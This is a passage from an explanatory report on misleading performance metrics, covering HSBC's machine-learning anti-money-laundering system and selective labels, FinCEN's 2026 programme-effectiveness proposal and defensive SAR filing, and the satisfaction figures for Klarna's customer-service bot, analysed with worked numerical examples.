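| Launderers flagged | 950 | 950 | 700 | 950 |
| Alerts recorded as false | 49,950 | 19,980 | 19,980 | 19,980 |
| Recorded false discovery rate | 98.1% | 95.5% | 96.6% | 39.3% |
| Launderers missed | 50 | 50 | 300 | 50 |

A better model separates launderers from honest customers more sharply, so it eliminates only false alerts. With a higher threshold, the bank investigates fewer customers and misses 250 more launderers. Yet the two changes look almost the same in a management report. In both cases, alerts fall by 59%, the statistical false-positive rate falls from 5% to 2%, and the false discovery rate improves. The 250 launderers do not appear in any of these numbers because nobody investigates them.

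A threshold can also become stricter without anyone raising it. Google Cloud's *Best practices for your investigation process* advises banks to re-evaluate their threshold whenever they retrain the model, because the same score may then correspond to a different level of risk.

Merrill Lynch, the brokerage arm of Bank of America, used its parent's software to give each group of suspicious events a risk score and send groups with at least 20 points to investigators, according to an order by the US securities regulator, the SEC. The compliance vendor AML Watcher reports that the SEC found internal analyses from as early as April 2020 showing that many groups below the cut-off would probably have led to suspicious activity reports. InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine* reports that the findings cover April 2020 to September 2024 and that Merrill neither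 admitted nor denied wrongdoing.

Relabelling changes only the records. In the table, investigators review the same 50,900 alerts as before but mark 29,970 innocent customers as suspicious. A bank that did this openly would file more than 30 times as many reports, which its supervisor would notice. A bank could do it less visibly by closing doubtful cases as "inconclusive" and leaving them out of the false-positive count. HSBC cannot have achieved its result by relabelling alone, because the number of alerts also fell.

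### HSBC's evidence of better detection

HSBC's best evidence against the higher-threshold explanation is that it reports at least twice as many SARs as before. Raising the threshold on its old system would only have removed alerts, so it could not have produced additional true ones. In the example, a higher threshold cuts reports from 950 to 700.

However, a small change in investigators' standards could hide a loss of detection. Suppose the million-customer bank raises its threshold and keeps 700 true alerts among 20,680. Previously, its investigators reported only the 950 real launderers. To double the number of reports to 1,900, they would have to report all 700 remaining launderers and 1,200 innocent customers, or

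1,200 ÷ 19,980 = 6% of the false alerts

The bank could then announce that it had cut alerts by 60% and found twice as much suspicious activity, while catching 250 fewer launderers. For a fourfold increase in suspicious activity, investigators would have to report about 16% of the innocent customers they review.

HSBC has not published any check on whether its investigators' standards changed along with their work. Investigations at Bank A became about 50% faster, according to the HKMA's case study. HSBC told Katkov that the new system gives investigators a better starting point, which may explain the increase in speed. But the way a case is presented could also affect the investigator's decision. Google Cloud suggests showing investigators the factors that most raised a customer's score, and notes that some banks hide the factors that lowered it because investigators find them hard to use.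 An investigator who sees mainly grounds for suspicion may be more willing to file a report. HSBC could test for this by mixing cases from the old and new systems and having the same investigators judge them without knowing which system flagged each one.

The amount of crime may have changed too. May's comparison accounts for seasonal variation, but not for other changes from one year to the next. If criminals were using more of the bank's accounts in the second year, SARs would probably have risen even under the old rules.

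Even a genuine increase in detected crime does not reveal how much the new system misses. If the amount of crime stays the same and every report is correct, then

crime found now ÷ crime found before = new recall ÷ old recall

Since recall cannot exceed 100%, a fourfold increase means that the old system caught at most 25% of the crime. Taken at face value, HSBC's figures imply that its old rules missed at least half of the detectable crime in commercial banking and around three-quarters or more in retail. A fourfold increase could have raised recall from 24% to 96% or from 2% to 8%, and the figures set no minimum on the share of crime that the new system misses.

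The UK's Financial Conduct Authority fined HSBC £63.9 million for serious weaknesses in its monitoring from 2010 to 2018. According to the authority's statement, as reproduced by Caproasia, HSBC had failed to properly test and update the settings that determined whether a transaction looked suspicious. May's comparison begins more than two years after that period, so HSBC may have fixed its rules by then. If it had not, the new system was compared with weak rules that were easy to outperform.

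Katkov reports that HSBC also required the new system to beat the old one in operational tests before it went live in each country. These tests are potentially stronger evidence than the yearly comparison. If both systems score the same customers in the same months, a change in the amount of crime cannot explain a difference in their results, and the bank can see which cases the old rules caught and the new model missed. According to the HKMA, Bank A also had to show several regulators that detection would be at least as good as before, and supervisors can ask for data that the public never sees.

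The tests' value as evidence depends on how HSBC defined "outperforms", which it has not published. If HSBC looked only at SAR conversion, the higher threshold in the example would pass, because conversion rises from 1.9% to 3.4%, even though 250 more launderers escape. It would fail if HSBC required more true cases in total. But a higher total could still hide a fall in detection of particular crimes. Katkov notes that the early results centred on networks of money mules, people who pass criminal money through their own accounts. A system could find more true cases in total by catching many more mules, while finding fewer corrupt officials.

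Comparing two systems also doesn't show how many launderers both miss. To count them, the bank needs to know which of the customers that neither system flagged are laundering money.

### Recall among known cases

Google's documentation does tell banks how to measure recall, but only among cases they already know about. Google Cloud calls the measure observed recall:

observed recall = known cases the model would have flagged ÷ all known cases

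To calculate observed recall, a bank runs the model on past data and compares the scores with the outcomes of past investigations. The known cases may be customer exits, where the bank ended its relationship with someone it had investigated. In Google Cloud's *Lifecycle of a risk case*, a finished case counts as positive if it led to an exit and negative otherwise. Observed recall can therefore measure something different from HSBC's published gain, which counts SARs.

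Google Cloud's *Evaluate a model* gives sample output for a bank with 60 known cases. At 5,000 investigations a month, the model identifies 48 of them, or 80%. At 8,000 it identifies 51, or 85%. This helps the bank choose a threshold by showing that another 3,000 investigations a month would catch three more of the known cases. With only 60 cases, though, the 80% figure is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 88%.

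A larger sample would narrow that interval but would not correct for selective labels. Suppose that a bank has 1,000 launderers and its old rules found 400 of them. A new model flags 360 of those 400, for an observed recall of 90%. If it also flags 60 of the 600 launderers nobody knows about, its true recall is

(360 + 60) ÷ 1,000 = 42%

The bank can report the 90% but cannot calculate the 42%. The known cases are probably easier to detect, because someone has already caught them.

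### The training loop

Selective labels also affect later versions of the model. Google Cloud suggests retraining AML AI every month, and banks feed the results of their investigations back into it. An investigator's decision on one alert can therefore become training data for the model that determines whom the bank investigates later.

Those decisions contain errors of both kinds. *AMLgentex* (2025) points out that labels generated inside banks can be wrong because an investigator may report a customer simply out of caution or wrongly close a real case.

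According to Google Cloud's data requirements, a bank supplies AML AI with data on all customers in a line of business, but with investigation outcomes only for those it investigated. Most customers have no recorded decision, and the simplest way to train a model is to treat them as clean. Google Cloud provides documentation of its own labelling method to its clients on request, so outsiders cannot readily check how AML AI labels bank customers who were never investigated.

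Suppose a bank does count unflagged customers as clean, and 1,000 of its customers share the same unusual pattern of transfers. Of these, 100 are launderers. The old rules flag ten of the launderers, and investigators report them. The bank labels the other 990 customers clean, including 90 launderers. The true risk in this group is 10%, but in the training data it appears to be 1%. If the bank investigates only customers with an estimated risk above 2%, the new model flags nobody in the group, so investigators find no launderers there. Once the ten old cases have dropped out of the training data, the next model learns from 1,000 customers who all appear to be clean.

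Observed recall can improve while this happens. At first, the ten known cases lower it because the new model fails to flag them. Once those cases are too old for the test period, they drop out of the calculation and observed recall rises, even though the bank is still missing all 100 launderers.

According to Katkov, HSBC expects its conversion rate to keep improving through "continuous feedback loops". The rate may well rise because the model is getting better at finding crime. But it would also rise if the model were getting better at predicting which cases investigators will report and avoiding the kinds they tend to dismiss.

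A bank can escape this loop. A model can detect an unfamiliar scheme if it resembles a known one, and Katkov reports that HSBC's system identified misuse of business loans without a model designed for it. The bank also gets information from outside the loop when a relationship manager raises a concern or an external body makes a request. Google's system has a category for each of these, and another for exploratory alerts, which a bank raises to improve its data rather than because a customer's score is high. Exploratory alerts address the problem directly if the bank raises enough of them about customers its model scores as low-risk. HSBC has not published how many it raises.

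### The 2021 alert-triage study

Before HSBC made machine learning its core detection method, it used models to score the output of its rules and decide which alerts to send to investigators, Ranatunga told the conference. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs*, by researchers at the software company Feedzai and the University of Porto, tests a model of this kind. Unlike HSBC, the paper reports how many true cases the model loses when it removes false alerts.

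The data covered about half a million transfers, involving 400,000 accounts, that an unnamed bank's rules had flagged over roughly a year. Under 3% of the accounts were suspicious, meaning they had taken part in a transfer that appeared in a SAR. The researchers trained their models on the oldest 60% of the data, used the next 10% to choose among them, and tested on the most recent 30%. Testing on later data is closer to real use than mixing the months together, because a bank applies its model to new transfers.

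The researchers chose the 80% reduction in false positives by fixing the false-positive rate at 20% of the innocent accounts that the rules had flagged. They then measured what share of suspicious accounts the model still caught. Their best model without network information caught just under 80%. When they added the number of counterparties for each account and its neighbours, the share rose by 11.6 percentage points, to over 90%. Adding the distance to known suspicious accounts as well brought the total gain to 15.5 points, but only if the bank learned the outcome of each case immediately, which banks do not.

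Applied to the million-customer bank, an 80% reduction at 90% detection would leave 9,990 false alerts and 855 true ones. The false discovery rate would fall from 98.1% to 92.1%, and the bank would miss 95 more launderers. With both numbers available, a manager can work out the price:

39,960 false alerts avoided ÷ 95 launderers lost = about 421 false alerts per launderer

For the higher threshold in the earlier example, the same calculation gives 29,970 ÷ 250, or about 120. The triage model offers a much better trade-off, although a supervisor might still object to losing the 95. The bank could reduce that loss by using the scores to decide which alerts to investigate first, while keeping the rest.

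The 90% applies only to alerts that the rules raised. In the example, the rules missed 50 launderers, whom a triage model cannot recover, and the model keeps only 90% of those the rules caught, so overall recall falls from 95% to 85.5%. If the rules had caught only a quarter of the launderers, as HSBC's retail figures suggest its old system did, the same model would reduce overall recall from 25% to 22.5%. The study also uses SARs as its standard of truth, so if investigators wrongly dismissed a case, it counts the model's dismissal of that case as correct.

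HSBC's system scores all customers, including those the old rules never flagged, so it can find launderers a triage model would never score. HSBC could still publish a comparable pair of figures: the reduction in alerts, and the share of the old system's SARs that the new model would also have produced. Banks may not disclose information about individual alerts, as Jensen and Iosifidis note, but this percentage would not identify anyone.

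## Reports filed: FinCEN's 2026 proposal to judge programmes by effectiveness

HSBC's claim to find more financial crime is based on a count of suspicious activity reports (SARs). This measure is practical for banks because the law requires them to file the reports, they know the number immediately, and they can compare it before and after a software change. Convictions come years later, if at all, and banks seldom hear of them. Managers also watch the SAR conversion rate, the share of alerts that lead to a report, because investigators spend time on the alerts that don't.

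But a SAR records only that a bank was suspicious. Before the report can contribute to a conviction, someone in government has to read it, an investigator has to open or extend a case, and a prosecutor has to prove it. A count also gives every report the same weight, so a review whose reports cover far less money can look more productive. In U.S. Bank's look-back, the review of one money transmitter produced 431 reports on about $12 million, or about $28,000 each. The review of high-risk customers and cash vault services produced 162 reports on about $380 million, or about $2.3 million each.

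As in the HSBC example, a bank can raise both its SAR count and its conversion rate just by filing on more of the same alerts.

### Defensive filing

Banks have a reason to file reports on weak suspicions even if nobody sets a target. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* by Előd Takáts, published by the International Monetary Fund in 2007, models this incentive. A bank in the model knows more about its customers than the government does, but cannot be sure which of them are criminals. It risks a fine if it fails to report a money launderer, but loses only the cost of the paperwork if it reports an innocent customer. Higher fines therefore lead banks to report customers about whom they have weaker suspicions. Investigators have limited time and cannot tell from a report how strong the bank's suspicion was, so each report carries less information.

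The first two premises fit the United States well. U.S. Bank and TD Bank paid large penalties for failing to file reports, and US law shields banks from lawsuits over the reports they do file. Penalties for weak controls are still large. *Bank of America Hit With Historic $1.2 Billion Fine* (Meizlish, 2026) reports that the bank was fined that amount for illicit-finance failures.

A bank that wants to minimise its costs will report a customer if

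p × d × F > c

where p is the chance that the customer is a launderer, d the chance that the authorities discover an unreported one, F the fine and c the cost of a report. Suppose that c is $1,000 and d is 1%. The hypothetical bank with a million customers has 50,900 alerts, which its investigators sort into three groups:

- 1,000 strong cases, of which 600 are launderers (60%)
- 5,000 doubtful cases, of which 250 are launderers (5%)
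- 44,900 weak cases, of which 100 are launderers (0.2%)

The police have time to investigate 500 reports and pick them at random.

| Fine per missed launderer | Bank reports if p is above | Reports | Launderers reported | Share of reports that are correct | Launderers the police find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10% | 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 300 |
| $5 million | 2% | 6,000 | 850 | 14% | 71 |
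| $100 million | 0.1% | 50,900 | 950 | 1.9% | 9 |

The bank reports 350 more launderers with the largest fine than with the smallest, but the police find 291 fewer. Takáts suggests lower fines and a fee for each report, which would give banks a reason to hold back weak reports.

The result depends heavily on the third premise. If the police could recognise the strong cases, they would start with those, and the extra reports would only add some sorting time. Software can help by ranking reports on their amounts, wording or links to other reports. Investigators also search the reports by name once they have a suspect, and weak reports about other people barely hinder that search. Over-reporting therefore does more harm when the police rely on reports as tips than when they use them as an archive.

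A bank can report too little, as U.S. Bank did, and still file defensively. Investigating an alert takes far more work than filing a report on a case the bank has already investigated, so it can save money by investigating too few alerts. If it investigates a case and doesn't file, its records show what it knew, so it can protect itself by filing on most of the cases it does investigate. Both practices raise its conversion rate.

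### How many reports investigators use

The best-known American figures come from a banking lobby group, the Bank Policy Institute, which surveyed 19 banks for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 SARs, a conversion rate of 4%. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of SARs. If both rates applied to the same bank, about one alert in 625 would lead to a follow-up. For the European Union, Europol estimated in *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) that authorities investigated about 10% of reports further, a share that had barely changed since 2006.

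These figures are old, and the American one probably understates use. A bank notices a follow-up when an investigator contacts it, for instance to request documents, but not when someone learns enough from reading the report in the government's database. According to FinCEN (2026), 432 law enforcement, regulatory and national security agencies had access to that database in fiscal year 2024, and its portal had over 12,000 users, including some of FinCEN's own staff. US institutions filed about 4.6 million SARs in the previous fiscal year, or roughly 380 per user, so nobody can be reading all of them closely.

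Supporters of broad reporting answer that a report nobody needs today may matter later if its subject turns up in another case. A report with a 1% chance of matching an investigation each year, for example, has an almost 10% chance of matching one over ten years. But without evidence on the size of that yearly chance, the argument would justify filing a report on anyone. The government could test it with the database's search records, by checking how often investigators open reports that are five or ten years old and whether they learn anything new from them.

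### From usefulness to process

FinCEN proposed in April 2026 to rewrite the rules for anti-money-laundering programmes, which are the staff, procedures and systems that a financial institution must have. The new rules would cover about 369,000 institutions, including banks, casinos and jewellery wholesalers. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had criticised supervisors for a "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation". FinCEN presents the change as a move towards outcomes and wants programmes to give law enforcement more useful information.

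The proposed definition of an effective programme does not measure how useful an institution's information is to government authorities. In 2020, FinCEN asked for comment on a definition with three parts: the institution manages its risks, complies with its reporting duties, and "provides information with a high degree of usefulness to government authorities". The 2026 version drops the third part. A programme would count as effective if the institution has established it and maintains it.

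To establish a programme, an institution must have four things:

- policies, procedures and controls based on an assessment of its money-laundering risks
- independent testing
- a responsible officer located in the United States
- continuing staff training

To maintain its programme, a financial institution must carry it out "in all material respects". It must also direct more attention and resources to higher-risk customers and activities than to lower-risk ones.

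These are mostly facts about how a bank works, so the definition replaces one proxy with another. FinCEN made this choice because a bank does not control what the police do with its reports, and because a small bank with few criminal customers would score poorly on any count of useful information. FinCEN also accepts, in line with the FFIEC's manual, that no institution can catch everything. It rules out "paper programs" that meet the requirements only on their face. For example, if a bank's own tests show that a new type of customer is high-risk but the bank keeps treating it as low-risk, its controls are not reasonably designed.

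Under the proposal, FinCEN's director would consider, among other factors, how far a bank has provided "highly useful information" to law enforcement or national security officials when deciding whether to act against the bank or reviewing another agency's plan to do so. The director would make allowance for banks that have little to contribute because their business is low-risk.

### When a bank could be penalised

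The distinction between establishing and maintaining a programme matters most for enforcement. A bank that has properly established a programme would face FinCEN enforcement or significant supervisory action under the programme rule only for a "significant or systemic failure" to carry it out, while a bank that has not would remain open to any action. Federal bank supervisors would have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before taking significant supervisory action under authority it delegates to them, unless an unsafe condition required faster action. The proposal would not change criminal liability.

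This threshold would probably not have protected U.S. Bank or TD Bank. One of FinCEN's common examples of material failure is a bank that keeps ignoring warnings because its resources have become inadequate. U.S. Bank's anti-money-laundering officer had sent such warnings in writing, and the below-threshold tests supported them. Another is a monitoring system that fails to capture "material volumes or types of transactions", which describes TD Bank's exclusion of 92% of its transactions.

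A supervisor might find it harder to act early. In 2005, U.S. Bank's internal documents described its caps as a risk, but the look-back that showed their effects was ten years away. An examiner who found the same caps under the new rule would have to decide whether they were already a significant failure. The examiner could still comment informally, and FinCEN counts informal comments among the warnings that a bank must reasonably address, but the bank would risk less by ignoring the first one.

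The threshold would do less to discourage defensive filing. It would limit actions based on the programme rule, but the duty to report suspicious transactions comes from a separate rule. A bank could still face a penalty for wrongly deciding not to report a doubtful customer, and nothing in the proposal would penalise it for reporting too much. FinCEN acted more directly in October 2025, when it and the bank supervisors published answers to common questions about SARs, partly to stop institutions from doing work that does not help law enforcement.

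### Comments and current status

Comments on the proposal closed on 9 June 2026. Many of its features respond to objections to a 2024 draft, which drew 86 comments and which FinCEN has withdrawn. Commenters had complained that the 2024 wording on resources would not protect a bank that moved staff away from low-risk customers, and FinCEN adopted the stronger wording of the statute. Several wanted assurance that "effective" did not mean "perfect". Others objected to having only six months to comply, and FinCEN now proposes twelve. Commenters on the 2020 draft had worried about ambiguous rules and inconsistent examiners. K2 Integrity, a consultancy, expects the success of the 2026 version to depend as much on how supervisors apply it as on the text.

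The law firm Morrison Foerster still described the rule as a proposal in late October, in its newsletter *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). Three bank supervisors had issued matching proposals in April, and the Federal Reserve followed in July. The Federal Reserve's proposal omits the 30 days' notice to FinCEN, as the accounting firm BDO points out, so the agencies have yet to settle how much influence FinCEN will have. Because the final rule would take effect twelve months after FinCEN issues it, banks will work under the existing rules until at least late 2027.

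Those rules have meanwhile had a poor review from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, and two regional bodies. *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* (Appel, 2026) reports their conclusion that the United States is falling short. The evaluation covers the position at the time of a visit in March 2026, the month before FinCEN published its proposal (FATF, 2026).

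### Credit for using AI

FinCEN would not require any particular technology, but it encourages institutions to consider machine learning and generative AI. It promises that institutions that experiment responsibly will not face a greater risk of enforcement solely because they used new technology. It also shares some of the banks' concerns that supervisors' guidance on validating models is poorly suited to anti-money-laundering software.

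Besides removing a deterrent, the proposal would have the director consider innovative work that produces "demonstrable outputs" as evidence of effectiveness, including the effective use of AI, when deciding whether to act against a bank. The effect of this provision depends on which outputs count. A drop in alerts like HSBC's is demonstrable, but a bank could also produce one by raising its alert threshold. A bank that wanted credit for its AI could choose the outputs that are easiest to show. FinCEN asked commenters how the director should weigh such work, so the standard is still open.

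The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks including HSBC and Bank of America, takes a similar position. Its *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity* (2024) called for judging monitoring by its outcomes. A second part, published in 2025, covered the move to AI and argued against long parallel runs, in which a bank operates its old and new systems side by side. The member banks have an interest in both positions, because supervisors judge them on their monitoring and shorter parallel runs would save them the cost of operating two systems.

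A large bank may not need a long parallel run to check the common types of case. If a new system flags all of the first 300 cases that the old one turned into reports, the bank can be 95% confident that the new system misses no more than about 1% of such cases. HSBC, for example, filed more than 300 SARs a day in 2025. But if a bank reports a certain type of crime only six times a year, it would take 50 years to collect 300 cases. For rare crimes, a bank that cuts the parallel run short needs other evidence, such as the new model's results on old cases it was not trained on.

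### How banks could game effectiveness

If FinCEN gives banks credit for useful information, usefulness becomes a target too. The simplest way to raise the share of useful reports is to file fewer, much as a cap on alerts can raise a bank's yield. In the defensive-filing example, omitting the doubtful cases raises the share of correct reports from 14% to 60%, but 250 launderers are no longer reported. If the measure is instead the number of useful reports, a bank can raise it by reporting everyone.

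Banks could also choose easy cases. Suppose a useful report takes five hours for a simple fraud and 50 for a corrupt official. With 1,000 hours, a team can produce 200 of the first kind or 20 of the second. A manager judged on the number of useful reports would choose the fraud cases, even though victims often report fraud to the police and corruption has fewer witnesses.

The government's list of priorities might make this worse. Institutions would have to review the list and include it in their risk assessments where appropriate. Fraud, one of the eight priorities FinCEN issued in June 2021, is so broad that a bank could describe much of its ordinary work as a national priority. FinCEN anticipates some of this, warning that a perfunctory review would not be enough and that banks should not automatically dismiss apparent structuring as unrelated to a priority.

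The list can also go out of date without anyone gaming it. The law requires an update at least every four years, but the April 2026 proposal still discusses the 2021 version. FinCEN concedes that the government's priorities may have changed since then. A bank that followed the list faithfully could be concentrating on the examples of fraud that stood out in 2021.

A report can be useful even if the bank's own monitoring did not detect the customer. When the police send a bank a subpoena about a customer, the bank has good reason to examine the account and may file a SAR. Investigators are very likely to read that report because they are already interested in the customer, and it may contain details they lacked. If 40 of a bank's 100 useful reports followed a subpoena, its monitoring produced at most 60 of them.

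### Feedback from law enforcement

To expose these tactics, investigators would have to record, for each report they open, whether it told them something new, what crime it concerned, and whether they had contacted the bank first. FinCEN could combine the answers and send each bank its totals, which would reveal little about individual investigations. When Congress reformed the law in 2020, it wanted more routine feedback between banks, regulators and law enforcement. FinCEN's proposal describes how banks may use feedback they receive, but its programme requirements apply to financial institutions, not to law enforcement.

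Even good records would cover only the reports that investigators opened. An unopened report might be worthless, or nobody might have had time for it. An agency could estimate the share of useful reports by drawing a random sample and investigating each one thoroughly. With 400 reports and a true usefulness rate of 4%, the estimate would usually be within about two percentage points, which is close enough to tell 4% from 10% but not to rank banks with similar rates.

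Feedback on reports also cannot reveal the launderers whom a bank never reported. For that, the authorities would have to start from proven cases, find out which banks the launderers had used, and check whether each bank had filed a report before anyone asked about the customer:

share detected = proven launderers the bank had already reported ÷ all proven launderers who used the bank

This comes closer to recall than anything a bank can calculate from its own alerts. It is still likely to be too high, because some of the convictions would not have happened without a bank's report. The authorities could reduce this bias by counting only cases that began in another way, such as with an informant or a victim's complaint. Suppose 100 convicted launderers used a bank, and the bank had reported 50 of them. If 30 of the cases began with the bank's own reports, excluding them leaves 70 cases, of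 which the bank had reported 20. The share detected falls from 50% to 29%.

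## Satisfaction scores and call volumes: the service bots of Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

A bank can ask customers whether a bot solved their problem, and they usually know. This seems to make customer service easier to judge than reports of suspected money laundering, where the bank may never learn whether it was right. But many customers don't answer, and an average of the answers can hide the kinds of problem that a bot handles badly.

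Klarna, a Swedish bank best known for letting online shoppers pay later, reports that customers are as satisfied with its bot as with human agents. However, its chief executive has conceded that a focus on cost lowered quality. Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's largest banks, announced 45 job cuts after its bot had supposedly reduced calls, but reversed the decision a month later.

### Klarna's published figures

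In February 2024 Klarna published results from the first month of its bot, which uses OpenAI's technology. OpenAI's *Klarna* lists those results, and *Klarna CEO* (Kantrowitz, 2025) gives the figures that Klarna supplied 15 months later.

| Measure | February 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of service chats | Two-thirds | Two-thirds |
| Monthly volume | 2.3 million conversations | 1.3 million "errands" |
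| Equivalent in full-time agents | 700 | About 800 |
| Customer satisfaction | On par with human agents | Same average as human agents |
| Repeat inquiries | 25% fewer | 25% fewer |
| Average time to resolve a problem | Under 2 minutes, against 11 previously | 2 minutes, against 11 for human agents |

In the third quarter of 2025, Klarna said its bot was doing the work of more than 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million, according to the trade publication CX Dive (2025). Klarna still described customer satisfaction with the bot as "on-par" with satisfaction with human agents. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, also cited a net promoter score of 73, a measure of how willing customers are to recommend a company. That score covers all of Klarna, so it is little help in judging the bot.

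The number of agents depends on how Klarna converts chats into jobs, and the conversion appears to have changed. The figures work out to about 3,300 conversations per agent in the first month and about 1,600 errands per agent in May 2025. One errand may take several conversations, and Siemiatkowski told Kantrowitz that the bot had become better at complex errands, which presumably take human agents longer. Either could explain the difference, but the rise from 700 agents to 853 does not by itself show that the bot served more customers.

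### The chief executive's concession

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that "what you end up having is lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* adds that Klarna was recruiting so that customers could always reach a person. It was testing a group of remote employees, who it hoped would eventually replace the few thousand agents it hired through outside suppliers. In September, Siemiatkowski told Reuters that Klarna had "over indexed a little bit" on cutting costs and had spent six months correcting course.

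Many commentators concluded that the bot had failed. Quartz's *Klarna credits AI for revenue boost as its growth surges* states as fact that service quality declined and customers became dissatisfied. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and that the bot could not handle more complicated questions. She also suggested that Klarna had timed its cost-cutting to look good before it went public.

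Klarna has not accepted that account. In its report for the first quarter of 2025, it claimed "no drop in consumer satisfaction" after it introduced the bot. Siemiatkowski told Kantrowitz that the headlines about a retreat were wrong and that Klarna was giving the bot more work.

The concession and the satisfaction figures may both be accurate. Siemiatkowski's next sentence to Bloomberg was about investing in human support, so the "lower quality" may have referred partly to the human agents. In *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, March (2025) reports Siemiatkowski's view that customer service had long relied on outsourced agents who knew little about the product and followed rigid templates. If Klarna's agents were like this, a bot could match their satisfaction scores without being very good.

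The figures could also be accurate if the bot served some customers well and others badly.

### How equal averages can hide worse service

In an invented example, a bank receives 1,000 chats, 700 simple and 300 complex. Its bot handles about two-thirds of them, the same share as at Klarna, but it gets most of the simple ones.

| | Simple chats | Complex chats | All chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handled by the bot | 600 | 60 | 660 |
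| Customers satisfied with the bot | 82% | 45% | 78.6% |
| Handled by staff | 100 | 240 | 340 |
| Customers satisfied with staff | 88% | 74% | 78.1% |

The averages in the last column come from weighting each score by the number of chats:

bot: (600 × 82% + 60 × 45%) ÷ 660 = 78.6%

staff: (100 × 88% + 240 × 74%) ÷ 340 = 78.1%

Staff do better than the bot by 6 percentage points on simple chats and by 29 on complex ones, yet the bot has a slightly higher average. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because simple chats make up 91% of the bot's work but only 29% of the staff's.

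To remove the effect of the mix, the bank can apply both sets of scores to the same 700 simple and 300 complex chats:

bot: 70% × 82% + 30% × 45% = 70.9%

staff: 70% × 88% + 30% × 74% = 83.8%

The bot is now almost 13 points behind. If staff had handled the bot's 660 chats equally well, about 572 of those customers would have been satisfied instead of 519. The bank might still decide to use the bot, since it costs less and answers at once, but it would know how many fewer customers would be satisfied.

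If the bot in the example had matched the staff on both kinds of chat, it would have averaged 86.7% because its chats were easier. So when a bot gets the easier cases, an average equal to the staff's can mean it does worse on at least one kind. This holds only if staff score lower on complex problems than on simple ones.

Klarna did not break down its satisfaction scores by type of problem in any of these announcements, but there are signs that its bot gets easier work. March also quotes Siemiatkowski as saying that AI often handles basic tasks, such as checking a payment's status, more efficiently than people do, but that customers with complex problems tend to be more satisfied with a skilled agent. Julie Geller, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, inferred in CX Dive (2025) that Klarna had kept its scores steady by giving the bot high-volume, low-complexity requests.

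Klarna's staffing figures also suggest that the bot handled less demanding chats. In CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, Siemiatkowski said that the company had needed 3,000 agents on average and that the bot did the work of about 700. The bot therefore did only about 23% of the agents' work, although it took two-thirds of the chats. Agents also answer the phone, which explains some of the difference but probably not all of it.

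### Bain's scores for US banks

The consultancy Bain & Company has compared satisfaction by type of task at US banks. CX Dive reports the results on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Digital channels | Human agents |
|---|---|---|
| Basic tasks, such as transferring money | 49 to 72 | 44 to 54 |
| Complex tasks, such as disputing a charge | 31 to 53 | 44 to 63 |

Digital channels tend to score higher on basic tasks and human agents on complex ones. This matches Siemiatkowski's description and is more favorable to bots than the invented example, in which staff were better at both. "Digital channels" may also include apps and websites, so the scores do not directly measure chatbots.

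With Bain's scores, a bot's average can look better than it should. At the midpoint of each range, and with the mix of chats from the invented example, the bot would average 58.8 and staff 52.2. A manager might conclude that the bot should handle everything, although it would score 11.5 points below staff on complex tasks. The ranges for complex tasks do overlap, with the best digital channels outscoring the weakest human service.

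Human agents in Bain's data also score about as well on complex tasks as on basic ones. If Klarna's agents are similar, easier work gives the bot less of an advantage than in the invented example, and equal averages are weaker evidence of a problem. Settling this would require Klarna's own scores by type of task.

Bain also attributes low scores on complex tasks to customers refusing to accept a bad outcome from a bot. A customer may rate a bot lower than a member of staff even if both correctly refuse to refund a disputed charge. Satisfaction scores can also be too high, since customers may be pleased with wrong advice.

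Klarna's claim that satisfaction did not drop is in some ways more informative than its comparison of the bot with staff. In the invented example, satisfaction across all 1,000 chats falls from 83.8%, when staff handle everything, to 78.5% after the bot arrives. If Klarna measured all its contacts in the same way before and after, a steady score would be evidence against a drop that large. The bot could still please customers with simple questions and frustrate those with complex ones, because the two effects could cancel out in the overall score.

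### Transfers, choice and resolution times

When customers fail to get help from the bot and then rate the person who takes over, the bot's failure lowers the staff's score. Suppose staff satisfy 84% of the 280 customers who come to them directly, but only 50% of the 60 who arrive after a failed chat with the bot. The staff's average is then 78%, about the same as the bot's in the example. A bank can avoid this by recording one result for each customer's problem, however many bots and people handle it.

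Customers also choose whom they talk to. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that people who "choose to interact with the AI chatbot" are very happy with it. Customers who choose a person may have harder problems or dislike bots, so their ratings of staff are weak evidence of how well staff would have served the bot's customers.

The fall in resolution time from 11 minutes to under two is open to the same doubt. Suppose staff used to spend five minutes on a simple chat and 25 on a complex one. With 700 simple chats and 300 complex ones, their average would be

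70% × 5 + 30% × 25 = 11 minutes

In the example, however, the staff would have averaged only 6.8 minutes on the 660 chats that the bot took over. The bot would still be much faster, but by about five minutes instead of nine. Klarna's spokesperson later told CX Dive that "response times" had improved by 82%, which matches the fall from 11 minutes to two, so the two claims probably describe the same measurement, although responding to a customer is not the same as resolving the problem.

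### Customers who don't answer the survey

Klarna surveys customers after they contact its first-line support by phone or chat. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, the survey measures satisfaction and "contact resolution", meaning whether Klarna resolved the customer's reason for getting in touch. Resolution is closer to the outcome a bank cares about, because a customer can be satisfied with a polite chat that didn't solve their problem. Both measures, however, depend on which customers answer the survey.

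Suppose a bot and a group of staff each serve 1,000 customers. The bot satisfies 640 and the staff satisfy 780. Staff ask for a rating at the end of the conversation, and 20% of customers give one whether or not they are satisfied. With the bot, 20% of satisfied customers leave a rating, but only 10% of unsatisfied ones do, because many have already closed the window.

| | Bot | Staff |
|---|---|---|
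| Satisfied customers | 640 | 780 |
| Satisfied customers who answer | 128 | 156 |
| Unsatisfied customers who answer | 36 | 44 |
| True satisfaction | 64% | 78% |
| Reported satisfaction | 78% | 78% |

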